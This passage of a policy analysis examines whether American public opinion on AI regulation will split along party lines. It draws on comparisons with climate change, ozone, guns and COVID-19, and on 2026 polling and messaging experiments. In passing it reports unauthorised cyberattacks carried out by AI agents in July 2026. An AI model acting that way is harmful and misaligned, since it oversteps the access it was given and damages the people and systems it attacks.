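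Their most useful finding for campaigners is that Democrats who said they understood global warming very well were more likely than other Democrats to think its effects had begun, by 79% to 62%. Republicans who said they understood it very well were less likely than other Republicans to think so, by 37% to 44%. Guber found much the same pattern for worry in the 2010 poll. Both studies rely on people's own judgement of how much they understand, and a Republican who follows conservative news closely may well feel informed. It would still be risky to assume that explaining AI risk to everyone will bring the parties together.

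In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) offer a rival explanation, that many Republicans became sceptical because they kept hearing about climate change from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001, and used a computer to count possible influences in news coverage over the same periods. Cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. They also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans, which they read as further evidence that the cues cause scepticism. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that often criticises mainstream environmentalism, similarly argues that Republicans heard overwhelmingly about the dangers of climate change, and from politicians they opposed.

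A comparison with evolution supports the idea that cues from politicians affect public doubts about climate change. Scientists agree on both subjects and many conservatives doubt both, but American politicians often argue about climate policy and rarely about evolution. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that only the doubts about climate change depended on how much political news people took in.

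Merkley and Stecula's polling evidence is weaker on which party's cues caused the division. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, shows that attention to climate change there followed news stories and outside events. Democrats also talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is when Republicans and industry attack hardest. The timing also fits poorly with the simplest version of the backlash explanation. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice-president, released his film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, yet Republican belief in climate change was slightly higher in March 2007 than a year earlier. It fell sharply only around the time Barack Obama took office and Democrats prepared a climate bill. Perhaps people react more to the prospect of the other party making the rules than to hearing from it.

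The timing is equally a problem for the organised-doubt explanation, since the campaign had run for more than 15 years before Republican voters changed their views much. Defenders of that explanation could reply that the campaign won over politicians first, as the *National Journal* poll suggests, and that voters followed once there was a bill to fight about. If so, both explanations are partly right.

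Neither fully explains the climate split, because Guber found that the parties had also moved apart on air pollution, tropical rainforests and contaminated soil, none of which had a Gore or an equally prominent campaign against it. *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* (Antonio and Brulle, 2011), a comment on McCright and Dunlap's study, also treats the climate split as part of a broader polarisation. But the broader trend can't fully explain it either, because in 2010 global warming divided Democrats and Republicans more than any other national problem Guber compared, including health care and terrorism.

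### What became of the bipartisan efforts

Climate campaigners tried versions of both remedies now proposed for AI. In 2008, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection paid for television adverts that showed political opponents sitting side by side. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, shared a sofa with Newt Gingrich, a Republican former speaker. The televangelist Pat Robertson sat with Al Sharpton, a civil-rights activist.

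Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the adverts changed minds. Guber doubted that the adverts' campaign would work, because it assumed that people who know more about global warming worry more. Republican belief in global warming fell over the next two years, but there was also a deep recession and a new Democratic president, and belief might have fallen further without the adverts. The adverts certainly hurt Gingrich. When he ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2011, he called appearing in them the dumbest thing he had done in years.

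The business-friendly proposal was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. President George H.W. Bush, a Republican, had signed a similar scheme for acid rain in 1990, and John McCain campaigned on cap and trade as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008. Large companies, including DuPont and General Electric, joined environmental groups in calling for it. In June 2009 the House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it.

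Republicans who continued to support action on climate change suffered politically. Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin, though his constituents had other complaints about him. McCright and Dunlap describe climate scepticism as a litmus test for Republican candidates that year. In 2017 two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, proposed a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households, but Congress has not passed one.

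A policy from the Republicans' own tradition lost their votes once a Democratic president wanted it. That is discouraging for people who hope that presenting a policy the right way will prevent a partisan split over AI. Cost was also part of the reason, since 44 House Democrats voted against the 2009 bill too, many of them from places that depended on coal or heavy industry.

### Why ozone went differently

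Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the science for years and in 1980 formed a lobby against further rules. Yet the conservative administration of Ronald Reagan helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which committed countries to halve their use of CFCs, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Later agreements banned CFCs.

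Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the Antarctic "ozone hole" had little influence on the talks, although advocates often credit visible evidence for the treaty. British scientists had reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, which gave the public something to picture, but scientists had not yet established the cause when the negotiators met. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in time to help with the later ban.

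Substitutes for CFCs probably mattered more. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and shoppers barely noticed. CFCs in refrigerators were harder to replace. Chemical companies had promising candidates but little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheaper. Regulation would create a market for the substitutes, so they didn't all have to be ready before governments acted, but the companies had to believe they could make them.

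That helped persuade DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and the industry lobby to accept international limits in 1986. They feared that Congress or the courts would otherwise impose stricter rules on American companies alone. A treaty would also bind their European competitors. DuPont expected to sell the replacements too, and CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue. No large industry was left with a strong reason to pay one party to oppose the limits.

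Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of incompletely theorised agreements, gives a still simpler explanation in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Official estimates suggested that the United States would gain far more than it spent by cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone, but that it would spend more than it gained under Kyoto. If this difference decided the outcome, advocates can't repeat the ozone success just by copying its language or its meetings.

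Ozone could also have divided the parties later. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a senior House Republican, introduced a bill to repeal the American ban on CFCs, and some of the scientists who disputed climate change also disputed ozone depletion. The bill did not pass, and by then manufacturers had invested in substitutes.

Some of those substitutes, called HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In 2020 Trump signed a law to phase them down, and in 2022 the Senate approved a treaty on them by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American manufacturers wanted the treaty because they had newer gases to sell. Although climate policy had divided the parties for more than a decade, Republican senators could therefore vote for jobs and exports without taking a position on global warming.

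### Guns and COVID-19

Gun control took much longer to divide Congress than the story of the National Rifle Association's 1977 meeting suggests. In 1994, the House passed a ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" by 216 votes to 214, with 38 Republicans in favour and 77 Democrats against. When it passed a similar ban in 2022, only two Republicans voted for it and five Democrats against. Many of the Democrats who voted no in 1994 came from rural districts that Republicans later won, so some of the division came from members being replaced rather than changing their positions.

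The National Rifle Association supported many Democrats in the early 1990s and hardly any by the 2020s. The AI industry's donations to both parties are therefore weak reassurance against a partisan split, because a lobby can stop giving to a party once it sees no allies there. Some cross-party agreement on guns has survived, however. In 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators helped pass a narrow law that strengthened background checks on buyers under 21.

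COVID-19 divided Americans by party within weeks. In a Pew survey from 10 to 16 March 2020, before any state had ordered all its residents to stay at home, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to the health of the American population. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gollwitzer et al., 2020) found a similar divide in behaviour, using location data from about 15 million smartphones a day. Between March and May, people in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 reduced their movement and visits 14% less than people in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Local case numbers, population density and income didn't explain the difference.

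Hart, Chinn and Soroka, who had earlier studied climate coverage, found in *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage* (2020) that politicians were prominent in newspaper stories about the virus from the start and appeared in them more often than scientists did. Parties can take sides on a new danger without decades of expert discussion first, and they stayed divided over COVID-19 as deaths mounted.

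Even so, not every question about the virus divided the parties. On 25 March 2020 the Senate passed an economic rescue bill worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0. The bill sent people money, whereas the health rules closed their shops and churches. Republican voters also didn't always follow Trump, so party leaders may find it harder to end a division than to start one. His administration had paid for the rapid development of vaccines, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed.

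### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Five conditions seem to separate ozone from the issues that divided the parties. The table shows how far each one held and how far it holds for AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate change | Gun control | COVID-19 restrictions | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders in both parties back action | Yes | Some until about 2009 | Some until the 1990s | Only briefly | Yes, but Republicans are split |
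| People can see the harm and agree on its cause | Mostly | Not for decades | They see the harm but dispute the cause | They saw the harm but disputed its scale | For some harms |
| People can keep what they value | Yes | Only at a cost | Owners say no | No | Under testing rules, but not under a ban |
| The main companies accept binding rules | From 1986 | Some | Mostly not | Many resisted closures | Some |
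| The costs are small or widely shared | Yes | No | Owners bear most of them | No | Depends on the rule |

AI meets the first condition best, since Trump and Vance have publicly taken different positions on its risks. A party's leaders would seldom disagree this openly on an issue that had already divided the parties. This may not last, though. McCain was campaigning for cap and trade in the autumn of 2008, and within two years his party had largely united against it.

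Unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems are easier to see than a slow change in global temperature. But someone can accept that the attacks happened and conclude only that companies need better security. Existential risk from AI has no visible warning sign comparable to the ozone hole, and if advocates are right about the risk, waiting for one would be dangerous. COVID-19 also suggests that visible harm may not be enough to produce cross-party agreement when the remedy disrupts people's lives.

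On substitutes and cost, ozone is a fairly good comparison if advocates ask for testing and reporting rules, but a poor one if they ask for a ban on superintelligence. A company that has to test a model before release can usually still sell it, much as a company could still sell a spray can without CFCs. A ban would leave companies with no such substitute. Investors would lose the returns they expect, and patients who hope superintelligence will cure their diseases would have to wait for something else.

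The threat of domestic limits on CFCs pushed DuPont towards supporting a treaty that cut their use. State laws might similarly push AI companies towards supporting a federal law, but that law might pre-empt the states and require little of the companies.

These comparisons suggest causes but can't isolate one. There are only a handful of cases, and advocates chose them knowing how they ended. Genetically modified food, for example, has had determined opponents since the 1990s and has never divided the parties much, but it seldom appears in these discussions. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together, since a company with a substitute to sell has a reason to accept rules, and politicians find it easy to support rules that companies accept. The 2022 vote on HFCs comes closest to a test, because the parties had already divided over climate change and 21 Republican senators still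 voted yes. But the manufacturers had substitutes, wanted the treaty and expected to profit from it, so we can't tell from the vote which of these conditions an AI law would need.

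## Opinion surveys: how far Republicans and Democrats have moved apart

Until recently, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The table gives the percentage in each party who felt more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

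| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 (Republicans higher) |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 14 (Republicans higher) |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 (Republicans higher) |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 9 (Republicans higher) |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 (Democrats higher) |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7 (Democrats higher) |

A gap of 7 points is small next to the 54 points that separated the parties on Gallup's climate question in 2026. But it has changed quickly, going from 13 points in one direction to 7 in the other in three years, a swing of 20 points. The climate gap's largest three-year increase was 17 points, from 2007 to 2010.

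Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among the first group and fell by 14 points among the second. Pew found no significant change among other Democrats or other Republicans. Party cues would produce this pattern, because people with strong ideologies tend to follow politics closely and hear the cues first. But liberals may have become more concerned for other reasons, such as dislike of the technology billionaires who backed Trump. Some people may also have switched parties without changing their minds about AI.

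The share of Republicans who felt equally concerned and excited about AI grew from 31% in 2023 to 40% in 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%. Among Democrats, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from half in 2021 to about a third in 2026.

Trump's return to office probably explains part of the change. Between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, concern rose by 5 points among Democrats and fell by 5 among Republicans. Worry about the climate similarly depends on who is president. But Republican concern about AI had already fallen by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, under Joe Biden. Neither the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 nor Trump's attacks on the idea of AI risk that September can have caused the shift, because Pew carried out its latest survey in June.

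Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% to 75%. Among Republicans it barely changed, from 70% to 68%. Republicans became less anxious about AI in general, but most still expected it to reduce jobs. Campaigners who talk about jobs may therefore have a better chance of persuading them than Pew's main question suggests.

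### Why agreement depends on the question

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap three times as wide as the one Pew found in June. Yet about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Someone can hold one view without the other. For example, Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, told reporters that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI but that the speed didn't really bother her.

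Republicans and Democrats agree most about specific safeguards. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In each party, 72% wanted mandatory safety tests before release, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch (Cawley, 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*). *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports similar results. Nationally, 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules.

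The gaps are wider when pollsters ask about regulation in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of mostly the same people, one in February and March and the other in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though changes this small may be due to chance. A Reuters/Ipsos poll (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*) and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), both from October, show gaps of about the same size.

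The table lists these results by the size of the gap, along with one from a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in May in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

| Opinion | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should have to test AI for safety before release | AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | 72% | 72% | 0 |
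| Companies shouldn't build AI until they can control it | AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI that makes critical decisions should first pass a government test | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| A new federal agency should regulate AI | Program for Public Consultation | 85% | 79% | 6 |
| Rules should protect the public before they promote innovation | Fox News, in Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
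| AI is bad for society | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 80% | 54% | 26 |

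One explanation is that people agree until someone mentions the drawbacks. Safety tests are easy to favour when the question doesn't say who would pay for them, how long they would delay a product or what would happen if it failed. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that many people weren't weighing such consequences. More respondents wanted companies not to build AI until they could control it than wanted tests before release, even though the first demand is much stricter and could halt the industry.

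The lack of a stated drawback can't be the whole explanation, though, because the questions about whether the government has done enough don't mention one either, and the parties are more than 20 points apart on them. People answering those questions are also judging the Trump administration, and many Republicans are reluctant to say that it has failed. Fox's question does mention a drawback, less innovation, but few people think of that as a personal loss. The Maryland programme also normally shows people arguments for and against a proposal before they answer, so its high figures don't come only from people who have never heard the objections.

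The gap is much wider when a question names politicians. Annenberg's first survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled AI better than he had. The parties were 65 points apart, the smallest gap on any issue in the survey but nearly three times the gap on regulation. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* mixes up these two questions. It compares AI regulation with gaps of 65 to 76 points on other issues and concludes that the gap on AI is "almost nothing", but Democrats and Republicans in the same survey were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little.

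### Competition with China

Opponents of new rules usually warn that caution would let China win, and support for caution depends heavily on how pollsters present this argument. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose carefully, with majorities in every group, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Reuters/Ipsos asked a similar question in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

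Both questions let people assume that the country could be careful and still keep its lead. A Politico poll that same month asked about slowing down if the country might fall behind as a result. People were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down some of Politico's results by 2024 vote. Among Harris voters, 58% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 28% wanted it to continue. Trump rejects a pause, but slightly more of his voters supported one (44%) than opposed it (40%). This split is far from the near-unanimity of the AI Policy Institute's poll.

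Support for working with other countries also depends on how the question is worded. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet the Maryland programme found large majorities of both parties in favour of international treaties to regulate large-scale AI and to ban weapons that fire without a direct human command. Some Republicans who dislike coordination in general may accept a treaty with a stated purpose. In a campaign over a treaty, however, opponents would talk about American independence, and support would probably be closer to Fox's figure than to Maryland's.

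Trust in foreign regulators is another difficulty. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 2025, in which 54% of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The parties differed much less on China, which 73% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans distrusted. Advocates of a treaty with China would therefore need to persuade both parties that inspectors could catch cheating.

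### How many people fear extinction

Estimates of how many Americans take existential risk seriously range from a third to nearly two thirds. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a "high risk" that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few days earlier, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same as in August 2025. Many people evidently think a catastrophe is possible but not very likely.

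The partisan gap varies in the same way. In Politico's poll, 61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These totals include the 17% of each group who thought it almost certain. Another 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

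This makes it easy for campaigners to choose a convenient number. Some of the polls also come from organisations with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute wants regulation, and the Future of Life Institute polled people on its own principles. The Maryland programme chose most of its proposals from those that majorities in both parties had supported in earlier surveys. Its results therefore show that such agreement exists in competitive states and districts, but not how common it is across all the AI laws that Congress might consider.

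### Which dangers worry both parties

Annenberg's summer survey asked what effect AI would have on six areas of life over the next ten years. The table gives the percentages who expected a negative effect.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 45% | 12 |
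| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Employment and jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Environmental protection | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The survey included only 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so a gap of less than about 7 points could be chance, and the order of the middle rows means little. But the contrast between children and the environment is probably real. Environmental protection already divides the parties, and that division seems to carry over to how people think about AI. Inequality is similar. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, eliminate many jobs and leave people unable to make their own decisions.

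Talking about children, privacy and hacking would probably help coalition-builders get attention from Republicans. It would not necessarily help them pass rules on loss of control over AI, since a law on chatbots for children can leave the most capable models unregulated.

Data centres are a partial exception to the rule that environmental subjects divide people. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The change was about as large among people who answered both surveys, so differences between the samples can't explain it. Trump strongly supports data centres, yet many Republicans turned against them within four months. Voters evidently don't follow their party's leader on every question about AI, especially when they expect noise and higher electricity bills.

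Republicans are less hostile to data centres that might be built elsewhere. In the ABC poll, 58% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community, but only 43% of Republican voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll backed limits on building them, compared with 69% of Democrats. In a poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, described in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), 47% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats opposed additional data centres. A local campaign against a data centre can therefore unite neighbours from both parties more easily than a national campaign for a moratorium.

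### Whom people trust to regulate

Democrats have also become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI well. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in its ability to do so rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation in January 2026, about the same as in 2023. A stable overall figure is therefore poor evidence that an issue isn't becoming partisan.

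Most of this swing probably reflects who runs the government. Democrats' distrust of AI companies rose much less over the same period, from 59% to 65%. Still, Republicans' distrust fell from 60% to 53%, so the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. That is a small sign that Republicans are warming to the industry itself, although most still distrust it. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, in which 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy.

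People can want AI regulation without trusting the regulators. A Democrat may want strict rules but expect Trump's appointees to enforce them badly. That person may support a new federal agency in a survey, then like the idea less when a bill lets the president choose its head. Republicans could have the same doubts under a Democratic president. A bill that specifies what companies must do and leaves officials little discretion might keep more support in both parties when the presidency changes hands.

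The polls don't strongly support either side in the fight over pre-emption. In Annenberg's first survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, while 15% in each party preferred the states. But about a third of adults weren't sure, and people who want a federal lead may not want to abolish state laws. In the Demand Progress poll, 56% of Democrats wanted their leaders in Congress to block Republican efforts to stop states from regulating AI. When Fox News gave voters a longer list of possible regulators in December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

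Neither party has yet won most voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. An NBC News poll in March found a similar lack of trust (Washington Times, 2026). In ABC's October poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. The parties had been roughly level in April, so the Democrats may have gained a little.

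In an April Fox News poll, by contrast, almost everyone chose a party. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, with 84% of Republicans choosing their own party. People who would say "neither" if they could may still choose their usual party when they have to pick one, as they do in an election with two serious candidates.

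### Republican opinion after September

Most Republicans still wanted AI regulation after Trump's attacks on AI risk in September 2026. In October, 61% of Republican voters supported stricter rules in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and 61% of Georgia's likely Republican voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In the ABC poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government wasn't doing enough. In the summer, 58% had told Annenberg that it had done too little, but the two polls used different questions and samples, so the difference isn't good evidence that the attacks changed anyone's mind.

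Republicans disagree about the president's record on AI. In the ABC poll, 80% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, while other Republicans were split, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so roughly two thirds of all Republicans approved. Since 54% of Republicans wanted more regulation, at least a fifth must have both approved of Trump's handling of AI and wanted more regulation.

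These voters matter to anyone who hopes to win over Republican politicians. They want more rules but don't think Trump has done badly, so attacking his record may make them defend him. A message that asks him to finish the job might suit them better. But a Republican senator who reads these polls will notice that the voters most loyal to Trump, who are also the most likely to decide a primary, already approve of what he is doing.

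### Local officials

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from US counties, towns and cities in May and June of 2022 and 2023, with about 500 in each year. The share of Democratic officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84%. Among Republican officials it rose from 43% to 68%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the sudden attention to AI may have persuaded many Republicans that it needed rules. However, the researchers drew a new sample each year, so they can't show that particular officials changed their minds.

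The Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more likely to support nearly every kind of policy remedy, from bias audits to rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair. For campaigners, this means that agreement about the danger may not lead to agreement about the law. A Republican mayor can believe that AI will put many people out of work and still oppose raising corporate taxes to pay for a larger safety net.

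Both surveys took place under a Democratic president, before AI became a major national issue. The officials' views may have been easy to change then, and 52% of them felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials also have less reason than members of Congress to follow the national party line, so the narrowing gap among them in 2023 is weak evidence of how Republicans in Congress would vote now.

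## Experiments on messages and on who delivers them

Polls show where Republicans and Democrats differ on AI, but not what would change their minds. A Republican who worries little about the risks after hearing Trump dismiss them might never have worried much. Experiments avoid this problem by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference.

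### When a leader takes a position

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested whether Americans follow a party leader even when he departs from the party's usual principles. Trump suited the test because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on guns, health care, the minimum wage and other issues. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, the researchers randomly divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. Before giving an opinion, one group heard liberal statements by Trump, such as his support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour. Another heard conservative statements by him, and a control group heard nothing about his views.

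Many people moved towards whichever position they had just heard Trump take. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics moved most. A short statement from Trump supporting safety tests might therefore persuade his loyal supporters more than any campaigner's argument could. But participants answered straight after hearing the statement, so the experiment can't show whether their new opinions lasted even a week.

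In a December 2025 experiment, Politico and Public First (a polling firm, not the AI safety network with a similar name) asked people about bills with different endorsements and different effects on their taxes. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill Trump endorsed. On some measures, his backing had more than twice the effect of backing from other Republican lawmakers. Democratic endorsements hardly moved his supporters, while his opponents were willing to give up about $33 a month in savings to resist him. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that Trump's support for an AI law could lose it some Democratic votes as well as win it Republican ones.

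Few experiments so far have attached a party or a leader to an AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* comes fairly close. The institute, which wants tighter rules on AI companies, found that voters agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men made different claims, so voters may have preferred the claims themselves, regardless of who made them. A clean test would attribute the same statement to Hawley, to Chuck Schumer or to no one.

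Such cues probably still have room to work. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to compare Trump with Kamala Harris, 24% said she would have done "about the same" on AI regulation, more than on any other policy. The figure was 22% among both Democrats and Republicans. These people may not yet know where the parties stand.

Party cues also don't always influence people more than a policy's content does. John Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), gave people a fairly detailed description of a health-care policy along with the parties' positions on it, and the description affected their opinions at least as much as the cues did. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found that the relative influence of cues and content depends on how divided the parties seem. They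 gave people strong or weak arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill, and told some of them that the parties were far apart. People tended to side with the stronger argument when they thought the parties were close together, but those who thought the parties were far apart followed their own party even when its argument was weak, and felt more confident in their opinions.

That result is some of the best experimental support for trying to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. If it holds for AI, a good argument for safety tests will persuade more people before the parties divide over the issue than afterwards.

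### Arguing from the audience's own values

The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer tested moral reframing in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They had noticed that environmentalists mostly talk about harm and care, which liberals emphasise, and seldom about purity, which matters more to conservatives. In one experiment, about 300 people each read an article about the harm people do to nature, pollution contaminating land, water and bodies, or an unrelated topic. Conservatives who read about contamination gave more environmentalist answers than those who read about harm, and the usual difference between them and liberals largely disappeared.

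In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer found similar effects on other issues. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when they read that the armed forces help poor people get ahead. Few people argue like this unprompted. When the researchers asked liberals to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only about a tenth appealed to conservative values.

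Later studies partly support these results. Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) tested responses to candidates with progressive economic policies in two experiments on about 4,000 Americans. Conservatives and moderates liked a candidate better if he justified his policies in terms of patriotism, family and tradition instead of equality and social justice. But liking a candidate is easier than accepting a policy, and a real candidate's party label would probably have reduced the effect.

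ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* describes a much larger experiment, which tested ten well-known arguments for climate action on more than 13,000 Americans. A message about protecting the purity of American land was among the better ones, as Feinberg and Willer would expect. However, even the messages that worked moved attitudes by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects were also similar in both parties. If a purity message persuades Democrats about as well as Republicans, campaigners may just need a good message rather than a separate one for each party.

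*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin and colleagues, 2023) offers more support for tailoring messages. The researchers used earlier tests to choose which advert to show each person, and compared the results with those of simpler strategies. Tailored adverts were on average at least 70% more persuasive, but mainly on one of the two policies studied. Choosing adverts by more than one personal trait didn't help further. For AI, this would favour at most two or three versions of a message, and only if tests show that they work better than a single good one.

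### Endorsements from both parties

Campaigners can also keep the same message and change who delivers it. If one leader's endorsement attracts that leader's party and repels the other, a joint endorsement ought to attract both. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (Flores and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in seven countries, including the United States. Nearly 13,000 people judged pandemic policies that they believed came from politicians on their own side, politicians on the other side, a bipartisan coalition or neutral experts. People preferred policies from their own side to the same policies from the other side, but policies from experts and bipartisan coalitions won broader support.

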